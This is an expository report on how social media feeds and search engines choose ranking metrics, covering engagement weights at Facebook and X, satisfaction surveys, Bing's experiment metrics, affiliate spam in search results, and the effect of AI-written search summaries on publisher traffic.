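- Making tricks more expensive can lower quality. Suppose a recommendation is worth 1 to a creator and a unit of quality costs 1. If a unit of tricks costs 0.1, the most elaborate post worth making has 0.82 units of quality. If it costs 0.5, that falls to 0.33, because creators use fewer tricks and need less quality to make up for them.
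- Ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality. For a fixed set of posts, ranking by engagement is unbeatable on that metric, but creators make different posts under the two rules.

Immorlica and colleagues looked for the predicted link between tricks and quality in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, who had rated the tweets at the top of their feeds. Tweets whose authors seemed angrier tended to have more favourites, with a rank correlation of 0.13 in the engagement-based feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This is weak support for the model. Favourites are themselves a form of engagement, so the result may only mean that anger attracts favourites. A survey at one point in time also can't show creators changing what they write.

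In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour what it called meaningful social interactions, and it gave comments and reshares much more weight than likes. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive posts were now spreading furthest. Hagey and Horwitz describe the email in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, using internal documents that The Wall Street Journal obtained. Peretti's example was a BuzzFeed list of things that almost all white people are "guilty of saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many commenters were criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Posts about self-care and animals struggled to get attention, and Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

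BuzzFeed had its own interests at stake, since its traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018. But political parties in several countries told Facebook much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Facebook's own data scientists concluded that the change had "unhealthy side effects" on political and news content.

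These accounts are good evidence that some publishers and parties changed what they posted and believed the ranking was the reason. They are weaker evidence of the size of the effect, because nobody compared these publishers and parties with similar ones unaffected by the ranking. A Facebook spokesman replied that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before platforms like Facebook existed.

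Adaptation can also help users. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) models a platform that shows some viewers posts that aren't quite worth their time. The extra attention gives creators a reason to make better posts, which benefits the viewers who value them most. A platform that judged each recommendation separately would count the weaker matches as mistakes and might remove creators' incentive to improve their posts.

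### Why tests on past data miss these effects

Engineers often test a new model on records of what happened under the old one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that such a test measures performance on a fixed set of data, while performance after launch depends on data that the model helps to create. Police records contain crimes that officers found on the old patrol routes, and social media records contain clicks by users whose tastes the old feed had shaped and posts that creators wrote for the old ranking. A larger sample of the same records would make the test more precise but would still leave out how people change their behavior once the new model is in use.

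Live experiments can catch some of these changes, but small ones may miss others. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, report an example from the gaming platform Roblox, where they work. Roblox launched a new thumbnail format for its recommendations in two phases, each for a different group of users. Both times, the test before launch showed no significant effect, but analysis after launch showed an improvement. Creators had updated their thumbnails to suit the new format, which they had little reason to do while few users could see it. The recommender may also have learned to favour content that looked good in the new format. Similarly, changes to the ranking formula produced small gains in tests and consistently larger ones after launch.

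Zheng and Zhao don't give the size of these gains, and they offer their explanations as plausible rather than proven. In their cases, the small tests underestimated the gains because creators' responses improved the metric. Because small tests miss these responses, they could also overestimate the benefit if creators respond with more bait, or if a metric improves while the goal gets worse.

They suggest training each version only on data from its own test group, though this is expensive. They also suggest giving the new version to more users in stages to see whether its effect grows. But even when half of users have it, creators are still working for a mixed audience, so the test can only approximate what they would make after a full launch.

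## Recommendation: engagement and satisfaction as targets

To rank a feed by engagement, someone has to decide how much each action counts, such as how many likes a comment is worth. Creators then adapt to that choice, as publishers did after Facebook began to favour "meaningful social interactions" in January 2018. Leaked documents about that change give an unusually full account of how engineers chose the weights and what happened afterwards.

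### From predicted actions to a ranked feed

Hagey and Horwitz report that Facebook gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment. Further multipliers depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Without the multipliers, two posts might compare like this:

| | Likes | Angry reactions | Long comments | Score |
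|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 100 | 0 | 1 | 100 + 30 = 130 |
| Post B | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 + 50 + 300 = 370 |

Post B gets fewer than half as many interactions as post A but nearly three times the score. These weights ignore what the comments say, so ten insults count as much as ten congratulations.

The points above count past actions, but the value model that orders a feed applies the weights to predicted actions. Suppose 500 people saw each post and the next viewer is typical of them. That viewer has a 20% chance of liking post A and a 0.2% chance of writing a long comment, so A scores 0.20 × 1 + 0.002 × 30 = 0.26. Post B scores 0.04 × 1 + 0.02 × 5 + 0.02 × 30 = 0.74 and ranks first. For a viewer who never comments, the long-comment term is zero, so A ranks first with 0.20 to B's 0.14.

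Platforms often adjust this sum to get the final score. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide to the public code of X (formerly Twitter), lists five such adjustments. Facebook lowered the scores of posts that its software classified as harmful, for instance by half. But according to Nieman Lab (2021), which drew on a Washington Post investigation, a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and half of that was still enough to put a post at the top of the feed.

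### What followed at Facebook

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook but make that time more valuable. The company also had a business motive, because comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017 and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. The change worked by the company's own measures. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests in August 2018 it slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users, although time spent declined as predicted.

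Whether users were happier is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal comparison from 2018 in which the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5%. Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a holdout group that went without it for six months. But when data scientists repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many said the quality of their feeds had fallen.

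These findings are compatible. If half of the 100,000 respondents were in each group, the survey would usually have detected a difference of 0.02 SD, so the new ranking probably affected the average viewer's well-being very little compared with the old one. But the comparison would miss any harm from publishers' angrier posts, because those posts reached both groups. Users could still notice their feeds getting worse.

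Facebook began counting each emoji reaction as five likes in 2017, and one employee warned at the time that this could favour controversial posts over agreeable ones. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* recounts the dispute. Facebook cut the angry reaction to four likes in 2018 and later to zero, while "love" and "sad" ended up at two.

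After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, and Nieman Lab reports that their activity did not change. For three years, Facebook had given extra weight to a signal that made the feed worse without any measurable gain in use. But the fix was narrow, and in the example above it lowers post B's score only from 370 to 320, still far ahead of post A's 130, because comments supply 300 of those points.

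Facebook's researchers went further and proposed reducing the credit that the formula gave a post for comments and shares it was likely to collect later through a chain of reshares. In early tests, reducing this credit for political and health posts limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in the spring of 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed extending it to other topics, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but, according to her notes of the meeting, would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff" with the interaction metric. Facebook had introduced that metric as a means to users' well-being, but now any fix had to avoid materially reducing it. In 2021 the company stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts.

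Facebook had asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world. In 2020, another internal analysis found that posts with very high reach, especially the top 1–2%, were less often "good for the world" than average and more often "bad for the world". Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2019 analysis in which posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to count as low quality on Facebook's own scoring system. The bait example showed the same pattern, with the worst posts gathering at the top of the ranking. Bad posts matter more there because more people see them.

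### Weights in 2026

X published code that included its working weights on 13 August 2026, as Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, lists approximate values for the main positive actions:

| Predicted action | Weight | Equivalent in likes |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 | 40 |
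| Replying, quoting, or sharing by direct message | 5 | 10 |
| Following the author | 4 | 8 |
| Reposting | 1 | 2 |
| Liking | 0.5 | 1 |

Such a table is easy to misread because the score multiplies each weight by the probability of the action. A copied link adds 40 times as much as a like only if both are equally probable, and people copy links far less often than they like posts. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.1% chance of copying its link, the like contributes 0.025 to the score and the link 0.020. Engineers give rare actions large weights partly because those actions would otherwise hardly affect the order of posts.

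Negative actions have much larger weights. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of the code in December 2026, reports a weight of −55.72 points for "not interested" and 0.708 for a like, so a 0.1% chance that a viewer marks a post "not interested" cancels out an 8% chance of a like. The "not interested" weight was −43.2 in August, but the weight of a like has since grown faster, so the penalty has fallen from the equivalent of 86 likes to 79.

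Mick also found labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to the code's description, a post with the reply label gets no credit for predicted replies. This rule would counter one kind of gaming, but one of the switches that control it is missing from the public code, so Mick couldn't confirm that the rule was active.

The weights also go out of date quickly. Twitter published an earlier set in 2023, and Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted that the company had already updated the file once since its release. The August 2026 figures lasted less than four months. They are specific to X, so they don't show how TikTok or YouTube currently weighs a comment against a minute of viewing.

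### Why firms rank by engagement

Firms have a strong commercial reason to rank this way. In 2016 Twitter began keeping a random group of users on a chronological feed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis in which this group saw about 38% fewer posts a day than users with the normal feed. When Facebook tried a partly chronological feed, time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the experiment ended. These comparisons measure the effect of the whole ranking system, which includes quality scores and many other terms, so one can't attribute the entire gap to predicted engagement. Several other platforms that ran similar experiments reported similar results to the workshop, with effects that lasted for months or years.

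In a 2018 presentation titled "Is Ranking Good?", a Facebook employee described the company's attitude to ranking. The evidence in favour was "extensive, and nearly universal", since use dropped immediately wherever the company switched ranking off. But the employee also saw a social harm, as Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin report in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. The employee argued that because good ranking hides posts from friends who share few of one's interests, adding a friend has almost no downside. People therefore collect friends they don't much care about and share fewer personal things with them, and bad content has more ways to spread. Colleagues disagreed in the comments, and the presentation did not measure the effect. A launch test would not have detected it either, because it concerns what friendship on Facebook means to everyone.

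Engagement metrics also differ in quality, and a better one can help both the firm and its users. Suppose 10% of the people who see a misleading thumbnail click on it and watch for an average of half a minute, while 6% of those who see an honest one click and watch for an average of five minutes. The honest thumbnail gets fewer clicks but six times as much viewing time. In 2012 YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. The company reported that clicks dropped in the short term and retention rose in the long term.

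Later YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Total watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and passed that of a holdout group. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe concluded from cases like these that actions requiring more effort or intention, such as bookmarking a post or writing a longer comment, tend to predict retention better than a quick click. Facebook's 30 points for a significant comment followed the same logic. Angry arguments also take effort, though, which may be why this approach did more for retention than for the quality of conversation.

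### What users engage with and what they say they want

Engagement would still be a fair guide to people's preferences if they chose hostile posts because they wanted them. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) designed a study to distinguish what people engage with from what they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one on Twitter.

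Both feeds reflect the user's choice of whom to follow, so the comparison isolates what the ranking adds. The main differences, which Milli and colleagues measured in SD, were as follows:

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.12 |
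| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The ranking greatly changed how angry the tweets were but barely changed how much people wanted them. People wanted the political tweets it selected less than those shown in date order. Twitter's own experiments had found that this kind of ranking increased time spent on the platform, so engagement and stated preference diverged here. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance, and labels from GPT-4 gave similar results to the readers' own judgments.

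The study measured reactions only once, immediately after reading. Its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Testing whether such reactions add up to lasting hostility requires longer experiments, such as those conducted around the 2020 US election. There is also a dispute about whether to trust the preferences people state or those their behavior suggests. Economists have traditionally trusted behavior more, because people may give answers that make them look good. For example, someone might enjoy political fights but be embarrassed to admit it.

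A later study by Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, suggests that the gap depends on which actions a platform counts. They asked 715 American users of X how much they cared about each of 19 values, such as tradition, caring and achievement, and compared each person's ranking with the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. But the values that the feed's ranking amplified correlated negatively with users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

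The posts that people liked and reposted tended to fit their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies showed almost no correlation (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), probably because people often reply to object. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded actions, but Twitter's 2023 code had weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a like. If that weight still applied and all the other actions had been likes, replies would have carried about two-thirds of the total weight.

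Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which users argue with posts they dislike, the ranking system learns that these posts draw replies, and it then shows users more of them. They did not test this causally, and their data on individual behaviour came from only 961 actions by 149 people. In August 2026, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave the idea some support when he told critics that the predictor of replies had been the largest source of "ragebait", posts designed to provoke anger. By his account, X had since multiplied the reply term by 15 for friends' posts, which cut ragebait to about a tenth of its previous level. 404 Media reported his statement in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but X did not respond to the outlet's request for comment.

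In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025) tested what a platform would lose by showing fewer hostile posts, which audits like these can't show. They used a browser extension to hide toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, so that a random group of users saw less of it for six weeks. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements than the control group, and their own posts became less toxic. In a separate survey experiment, the researchers found evidence that toxic content arouses curiosity, and that people can engage with it more without being better off.

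This is consistent with Facebook's finding that ignoring angry reactions did not reduce activity, because Facebook only stopped rewarding one signal. An angry post could still rank high if people commented on it, whereas the extension removed the content entirely. A platform can probably stop rewarding a signal without losing revenue, but removing such content costs it revenue, and the benefit of more civil posts goes largely to other people.

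### A model of inconsistent preferences

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how a platform could harm its users even if it wanted to serve them. It assumes that people make some choices on impulse and others on reflection. If the next item in a feed is tempting, the user takes it on impulse, even if they would rather stop. If it isn't, the user reflects on whether to continue, taking into account that they may get carried away again.

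Suppose each post takes a minute to read, and the user has other things to do that are worth 1 point a minute. The first ten posts are worth 3 points each and the rest are worth nothing. A user who always acts on reflection reads ten posts and gains 10 × (3 − 1) = 20 points more than they would from doing other things. Now suppose each post after the tenth has a fixed chance of tempting the user to carry on.

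| Chance that each further post tempts | Average posts per visit | Net value of the visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 20 |
| 90% | 19 | 11 |
| 95% | 29 | 1 |
| 96% | 34 | −4 |

As the feed becomes more tempting, engagement nearly triples while the value of a visit falls from 20 points to 1. At 96%, a user who foresees how the visit will go would not open the app, so engagement would fall to zero. A platform that raised temptation in small steps and tracked only engagement would see it rise until just before its users left.

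Retention gives only a late and partial warning here. The user in the third row keeps coming back because a visit worth 1 point is still a gain, and the platform can't tell from its records that the visit could have been worth 20. A feed with 29 posts, each worth 3 points, would produce visits of the same average length but a value of 58. To distinguish the two feeds, the platform needs some evidence about what users think on reflection.

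*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* describes an experiment comparing two recommenders, one built around what people actually wanted to choose and the other around what they ideally wanted to choose. With the first recommender, people were more likely to take the suggestions and enjoyed them more, but they felt their time was less well spent, were less willing to pay for the service, and were less inclined to use it again. This suggests that a firm that gives up some clicks may recover part of the loss through loyalty, although what people say about using a service again is weaker evidence than whether they do.

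### Satisfaction surveys

The obvious way to learn what people think on reflection is to ask them. Cunningham and colleagues report that five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used predicted answers to item-level surveys in some form. Surveys have a statistical advantage over engagement because a small share of users accounts for most clicks and comments, whereas a platform can survey a random sample. Random sampling also makes the answers harder to manipulate.

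Users won't answer a survey question about every post, so the platform trains a model on the answers it has and predicts the rest. One platform reported that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with people's real answers. Assuming normal distributions, the top 1% of posts by predicted satisfaction would then average only 0.53 standard deviations above the mean on actual satisfaction. The predictions were also more accurate for some subjects and users than for others, so a survey term can work well for cat videos but badly for politics.

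Survey answers depend heavily on the wording. Workshop participants often found significant differences between asking whether a post makes you angry and asking whether it would make people angry. On five-point scales, most people choose 4 or 5. "Worth your time" is such a low standard that it hardly separates good posts from very good ones. YouTube therefore tried a scale with the options "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding", which gave satisfied viewers several answers to choose from.

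A company that chooses a survey's wording can influence the result. Some platforms have tested different questions until they found one whose answers matched their existing measures of quality. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers tracked other measures of misinformation. Choosing a question this way can be a sensible check that ordinary users agree with the company's policies, but the survey is then no longer independent evidence for those policies. The company may also use an innocuous question to justify a controversial decision to show a post to fewer people.

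Survey questions about the whole service avoid some of these problems but are much harder to use. Most ranking changes affect overall satisfaction so little that only the largest platforms can detect the difference, and a 2020 Facebook document described such measures as "often too noisy" for everyday product decisions. Item-level surveys are therefore the practical choice, even though people may judge a feed by its overall balance. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults who arranged news feeds considered the diversity of perspectives across the whole feed. A person who rates each of 20 posts on the same scandal as worthwhile may still wish the feed had shown only three.

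### Satisfied users and everyone else

Even a perfect satisfaction survey would measure only what the respondent wants. A post that mocks the other political party may please the people who see it but make life worse for the people it mocks. Milli and colleagues studied this problem by reordering the tweets they had collected. They scored each of a participant's roughly 20 tweets 1 if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not. They then made a "stated preference" feed from the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random.

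This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's, and it made readers happier. But nearly all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A ranking built on readers' answers could therefore reinforce the views they already hold, although readers' feelings about either side afterwards did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

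The result comes from a very small pool of tweets, half of which Twitter's ranking had picked for engagement. Readers might have welcomed civil tweets from opponents if the pool had contained more of them. The result also depends on how the platform breaks ties, because many tweets tie on a scale with only three values. When the researchers broke ties in favor of the less hostile tweet, hostile content fell sharply and readers did not see more from their own side. This version still gives people the tweets they say they want, and uses a judgment about the effect on others only where they have no preference.

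Platforms can also try to account for a post's effects on people other than the user by asking users whether the post is good for the world. But the answers measure only what respondents believe about its effects on society, and respondents can't observe those effects any better than the platform can.

Some of the harm depends on how many people use the product, so questions about a single post can't measure it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn and colleagues, 2023) asked American college students to put a price on their social media accounts. On average, the students would have needed $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks, and $47 to give up Instagram, if others in their network stayed on. Yet they would have paid $28 to have everyone, including themselves, leave TikTok, and $10 to have everyone leave Instagram.

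Students therefore valued a TikTok account at $59 when other people kept theirs, but would have paid $28 to be rid of the same account if only the others gave theirs up too. Many used the apps largely because they didn't want to be the one missing out. Each of them was right to stay, given what the others did, and the platform would have recorded each as an active, returning user.

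## Search: relevance, clicks and the supply of information

A search engine starts from a query the user typed, whereas a feed has to infer what people want. Search companies can therefore give human raters the fairly clear task of judging how relevant a page is to a query. But a relevant page can still be misleading or written only to earn a commission. A search engine can also satisfy its users while taking visitors away from the websites it depends on.

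### Scoring a page of results

Precision at k, the precision of the top k results alone, is the same whatever order those results are in. Order matters, though, because users look mostly at the top of the page. Discounted gain accounts for this by dividing each result's rating by a number that grows further down the page, log₂(position + 1). Suppose raters score five results from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (exactly what the user wanted):

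| Position | Rating | Divide by | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.58 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.32 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.58 | 0 |

The total is 3.93. The best possible order (3, 2, 1, 0, 0) would score 4.76, so this page gets 83% of the maximum.

Such measures assume that a user works down the list, gains something from each page and eventually stops. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in practice, estimates of this gain come from clicks and from third parties' judgments of whether a page is on topic. A rater can easily see that a page compares headphones, but can't easily see whether its author tried them. If a fake review replaced the third result above and also got a 3, the score would still be 3.93.

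Clicks come from real users and are easy to collect, but they are hard to interpret. A user who clicks nothing may have found the results useless, or may have read the answer on the results page. Click counts can also be wrong. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a piece of code at Microsoft that ran whenever someone clicked a search result. It slowed users down slightly, but recorded clicks went up because the delay gave browsers more time to report each click before leaving the page.

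### The bug that raised Bing's revenue

Two of the main long-term goals at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, were to increase its share of all searches and its revenue per search. A bug in an experiment gave some users very poor results. Those users each made over 10% more distinct queries, and revenue per user rose by over 30%. They searched again because the first results were bad, and they clicked more advertisements because the advertisements were more useful by comparison. If Microsoft had relied on these two figures, it would have made its search results worse.

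Kohavi and colleagues explain the problem by splitting the number of queries in a month into three parts:

queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose 1,000 users each have ten sessions a month and make two queries per session, for a total of 20,000 queries. If worse results push queries per session up to 2.2, the total rises to 22,000. If the frustrated users later cut back to eight sessions a month, it falls to 17,600. A short experiment could easily end before that drop.

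When search results improve, queries per session should fall because people find answers in fewer attempts, while sessions per user should rise as satisfied users return with new questions. The total number of queries depends on both, so it can rise either because people come back more often or because they need more attempts to find an answer.

Fewer queries per session can also mean that people are giving up, so Kohavi and colleagues want the figure to fall only where users complete their task, which is hard to observe. The number of users can't serve as a test result at all, because the experimenters decide how many people go into each group. That left sessions per user, which became a key part of how Bing judged its experiments. (Google later used long experiments to study a similar delayed cost, that of showing people too many bad advertisements.)

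Sessions per user is a much better metric than queries, but like other measures of retention it can't show whether the search engine misled the people who came back.

### Pages written for the ranking

Someone who searches for "best headphones" wants an honest comparison, but many of the sites competing for that search can earn a commission when a reader follows an affiliate link to a shop and buys something. Bevendorff and colleagues ran 7,392 queries of this kind on Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. They repeated the searches for a year, until September 2023, and saved the top 20 results each time.

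The engines did well by the usual standard of relevance. More than half of the results were reviews, and pages near the top were the most likely to be reviews. But 29% of Google's results and 42% of Bing's contained affiliate links, compared with 18% for a simple research search engine and 2.35% of pages in a large sample of the popular web. Higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links on average and more repetitive wording. The researchers classed only one of the 45 sites that appeared most often in Google's results as a dedicated site with authentic product tests. They classed 11 as spam or as review farms, which produce shallow product lists in bulk.

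Some careful reviewers earn their living from commissions, so an affiliate link doesn't make a review dishonest. The research engine searched a smaller collection of pages, which may explain part of the difference. The relationship between rank and quality holds only on average. Nobody checked whether people who followed these reviews bought worse products.

Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the start, which is evidence against the complaint that Google is getting steadily worse. Its ranking updates removed several spam sites, but affiliate pages gradually returned between updates, as one would expect when creators adapt to a ranking. Wording became more repetitive on all three engines, so removing the worst spam may not have improved the remaining results.

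Site owners have since begun to adapt to AI systems too. Companies now sell help getting sites into AI-written answers, though researchers disagree about how well it works. So far, chatbots bring publishers little traffic. Neowin, citing the analytics firm Chartbeat, put their share of publishers' page views at under 1% in December 2025.

### Searching to check a false story

Media-literacy guides often advise people to look up a suspicious story online. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) tested this advice in five experiments with Americans. In the first, about 3,000 people judged articles within 48 hours of publication, and the researchers encouraged a random group to search before answering. Six professional fact-checkers judged the same articles. Encouragement to search made people 5.7 percentage points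 more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true, a relative increase of 19%.

In three further experiments, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. After searching, the share who rated false articles true rose by 7.1 percentage points for new articles, 6.6 points for the same articles three to six months later, and 6.7 points for stories about COVID-19. In the first of these experiments, 17.6% of people who had correctly rated an article false switched to "true" after searching, compared with 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it and switched to "false".

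In the fifth experiment, the researchers recorded each person's Google results. One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". None of the searches for "famine" without the word "engineered" returned an unreliable news site, but 63% of those that included "engineered" did. Reliable outlets had little reason to use the phrase, which left a gap that researchers call a data void. The pages that best matched the phrase met the standard of topical relevance, but most of them repeated the claim.

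People often reached these gaps by copying words from the article into their search. About 9% of queries were the article's exact headline or web address. When the article was false, 77% of these queries returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. Belief in false articles rose among people whose results included a substantial share of unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. This is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it, because people's choice of words affected which results they saw. People with weaker digital skills were also more likely to paste in the headline.

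Searching also raised belief in true news, by 7.2 points in the first experiment and 15 in the fifth, both larger increases than for false news. In the second experiment, belief rose more for false articles (7.1 points) than for true ones (2.1 points). Searching may therefore make people more trusting in general. Since most people read far more true news than false, it could still improve their beliefs overall, even though it is a poor way to check the stories most likely to be false.

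A smaller study, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, found the opposite. After searching, 104 people rated misleading videos about a third of a standard deviation less credible than before. Their initial ratings were already low, and search results may have been better for those claims than for the newly published stories that Aslett and colleagues mostly used.

### Answers on the results page

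Since May 2024, Google has shown American users AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries of web pages that usually appear above the links. If the summary answers the question, the user has no need to visit those pages. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) followed 900 American adults for a month and found that they clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits to results pages with an overview.

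That figure doesn't show how many clicks there would have been without the summary. To find out, Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, gave 1,065 Americans a browser extension and followed them for two weeks. For a random group, the extension hid the overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space. Google would normally show an overview on about 42% of searches. On those searches, people made an average of 0.61 clicks to outside sites per search when the overview was hidden and 0.38 when it was shown. In their later figures, overviews cut these clicks by 39.8% and raised the number of searches without any click by 34.5%. Across all searches, including those without an overview, clicks were about 19% lower.

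More than 95% of people in both groups reported no change to their search page or were unsure. The two groups searched about equally often and gave nearly identical ratings for satisfaction, quality and ease of use. Google would not have learned what other websites were losing from a satisfaction survey or a count of searches.

Google argues that overviews make searching easier and more satisfying and lead people to helpful pages, which could increase both searches and visits. It also says that the remaining clicks are worth more to websites. The experiment supports neither claim. People with overviews did not search more, and when they clicked through to a site, they stayed no longer and were no less likely to leave immediately. But the experiment covered only two weeks of desktop use by people from a paid-survey site, and the benefits might be greater on phones or for particular kinds of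 question.

Unchanged satisfaction is also weak evidence of accuracy. Earlier research cited in *Investigating Click Behaviors* found that overviews appeared on 84% of searches about baby care and pregnancy, and often gave inconsistent information or lacked medical warnings.

### How much traffic websites have lost

A website's loss depends on how many of its visitors come from affected searches. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with the German versions of the same articles, whose readers mostly lived where Google did not yet show overviews by default. After May 2024, average monthly visits from search engines fell by 15.7% for the English articles and 10.8% for the German ones, a 5.5% fall for English relative to German (84.3/89.2 = 0.945). A comparison with French articles gave a relative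 fall of 4.8%.

That comes to roughly 100 million visits a month. An earlier version of the study estimated a fall of about 15%, and other papers still quote that number. The effect on people who saw an overview was probably larger than 5%, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and many searches there showed no overview.

News publishers report steeper declines, but the cause is less clear. Neowin reported that page views from Google Search fell 34% between December 2024 and December 2025, according to Chartbeat data. Some of this decline would probably have happened anyway. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that after May 2024 publishers were also losing visitors who came directly to their sites.

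Chatbots send even fewer people to outside websites than search engines do. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google queries, in American desktop data from October 2024 to July 2025. The two figures are not quite comparable, since many people open ChatGPT for tasks that don't need a website, such as drafting an email.

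Households that took up ChatGPT were making about 39% fewer conventional searches 20 to 30 weeks later than would otherwise be expected. But people choose when to start using ChatGPT, and other things that affect their searching may change at the same time. For a cleaner test, Shi and colleagues used OpenAI's decision in February 2025 to open ChatGPT's web search to people without accounts. Among households already using ChatGPT without an account, conventional searching showed no detectable change overall, but it fell by 36% among those that had searched little before.

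### From lost visits to lost knowledge

The larger worry is that websites will stop producing the information that search engines and chatbots summarise. With fewer visits, sites would earn less from advertising and attract fewer subscribers and volunteers. They would then publish less, and the summaries would eventually get worse. Agarwal and Sen predict that overviews may weaken the incentive to produce good content, but their experiment could not test this because a few hundred participants were too few to affect publishers' decisions.

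The clearest measured drop in contributions comes from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) cites research that found questions there fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This is a loss of public discussion, but not necessarily an equal loss of knowledge, because a question ChatGPT can answer may already have been answered many times on Stack Overflow. For Wikipedia, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study of the same period that found fewer views of articles resembling ChatGPT's output, but only weaker evidence that people edited them less.

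On Reddit, a discussion site, overviews seem to have increased participation. Google's overviews can cite most Reddit communities but not those with sexual content, which Zhang and colleagues used as a comparison group. After Google extended overviews to six more countries in August 2024, daily comments in the communities it could cite rose by 12% relative to the others. The gain was 2.3 times as large in communities built around opinions and personal experience as in those built around facts. People may still want to read a whole discussion about what it is like to live in Paris, even if a summary is enough to tell them the capital of France.

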